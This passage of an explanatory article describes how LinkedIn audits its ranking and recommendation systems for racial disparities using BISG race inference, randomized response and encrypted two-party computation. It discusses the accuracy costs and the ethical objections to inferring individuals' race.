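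3. The product team encrypts its results in a way that lets others add them up, or multiply them by known numbers, without reading them. The testing team multiplies each result by the member's group probabilities and adds up the products.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals. Both teams delete the data on individuals.

Encryption protects the data during the calculation, while the random changes protect people who stated their race if someone compares the results of many measurements. Each answer has a 94.7% chance of staying the same and is otherwise replaced by one of the other five categories. In differential privacy, which measures how much a result can reveal about one person, this setting has an ε of 4.5. Someone who answered "Asian" is therefore about 90 (e^4.5) times as likely to be recorded as "Asian" as someone who gave any other answer. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge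 that this would be weak protection on its own.

### What the protection costs in accuracy

The encryption barely reduces accuracy. Badrinarayanan and colleagues demonstrated the calculations without encryption in 2024. By 2026, Osoba and colleagues had the whole system in production, and in a test on artificial data its encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the known answers. The main burden was engineering, since testing the two-party software took at least ten times as much effort as testing comparable one-party software.

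The random changes distort small groups most. If 1% of respondents say they are American Indian or Alaska Native, more than half of the answers recorded in that category after the changes come from people who gave a different answer. LinkedIn also lowers any group probability above 82.5% to just below that level, so that nobody can distinguish stated answers from guesses. A member who stated a race therefore has a weight of less than 0.825 in that group.

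Both steps make the groups less distinct and tend to shrink the gaps between them. An analyst could correct for the random changes because their rate is known exactly, but the 2024 paper leaves that correction to future work. Neither paper reports how much the protections alter a measurement on real members.

The larger loss comes from the weighted estimator that LinkedIn runs under encryption, since even an exact encrypted calculation reproduces the estimator's bias. Osoba and colleagues note that members whose names and locations reveal little about race pull the measured gaps towards zero. Their confidence intervals also don't account for errors in the BISG probabilities.

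These limits affect how much reassurance the first production results can give. One test, of a system that ranks members, found no significant sign in the top six ranks that the system placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low or too high relative to others. The other test, of a system that recommends items to members, found no significant difference in recommendation quality among six racial groups.

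LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a gap at least 40% larger than an ordinary test at the 5% significance level does. In the recommendation test, every group scored below 80% of the system's overall average, which should be impossible if the groups make up the whole population. Osoba and colleagues think this probably happened because the measurement left out members abroad and in some US states.

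### Objections to inferring someone's group

Someone who declined to state their race may object to a company inferring it anyway. LinkedIn lets members opt out of the measurement, but this is weaker than asking for consent, because most people never look at such settings. Opting out also makes the remaining data less representative.

Someone could also misuse BISG to pick out people to exclude. Researchers designed it to study whole populations, but Fabris and colleagues point out that others later used it to identify individual borrowers who might be owed money from car-loan settlements. To limit misuse, LinkedIn deletes the probabilities after each measurement, requires legal approval and refuses to test small populations. These rules protect against misuse of the audit's own data, but anyone with a list of names and addresses can still run BISG from public tables.

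The categories are open to dispute. LinkedIn's six include no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent, but the US government's 2024 standard does. Federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt that standard. Osoba and colleagues defend using the categories by arguing that racial inequality is real even though race is a social construct, and that a widely used standard makes results easier to understand. They admit that this defence is weaker in Europe, where countries disagree about which groups matter.

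Fabris and colleagues add that wrong labels can hurt people, for example by misgendering them, and that assigning someone an identity can do harm even when the label is right. Proxies may also reinforce stereotypes, since they work by linking a group to its typical traits. Fabris and colleagues therefore prefer labels that people give themselves.

The usual reply to these objections is that bias goes unnoticed without measurement, and that the people it harms are often those the inference might offend. This is a good argument for estimating totals, but a much weaker one for labeling individuals.

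When an auditor adds up probabilities to estimate a total, individual errors largely cancel out, but if someone uses the same probabilities to decide who gets a refund, each error affects a particular person. Storing probabilities instead of labels does not remove this danger, because a probability of 97% is effectively a label. A regulator who wants to pay refunds could instead use the probabilities to decide whom to write to, and let the recipients state their own group.
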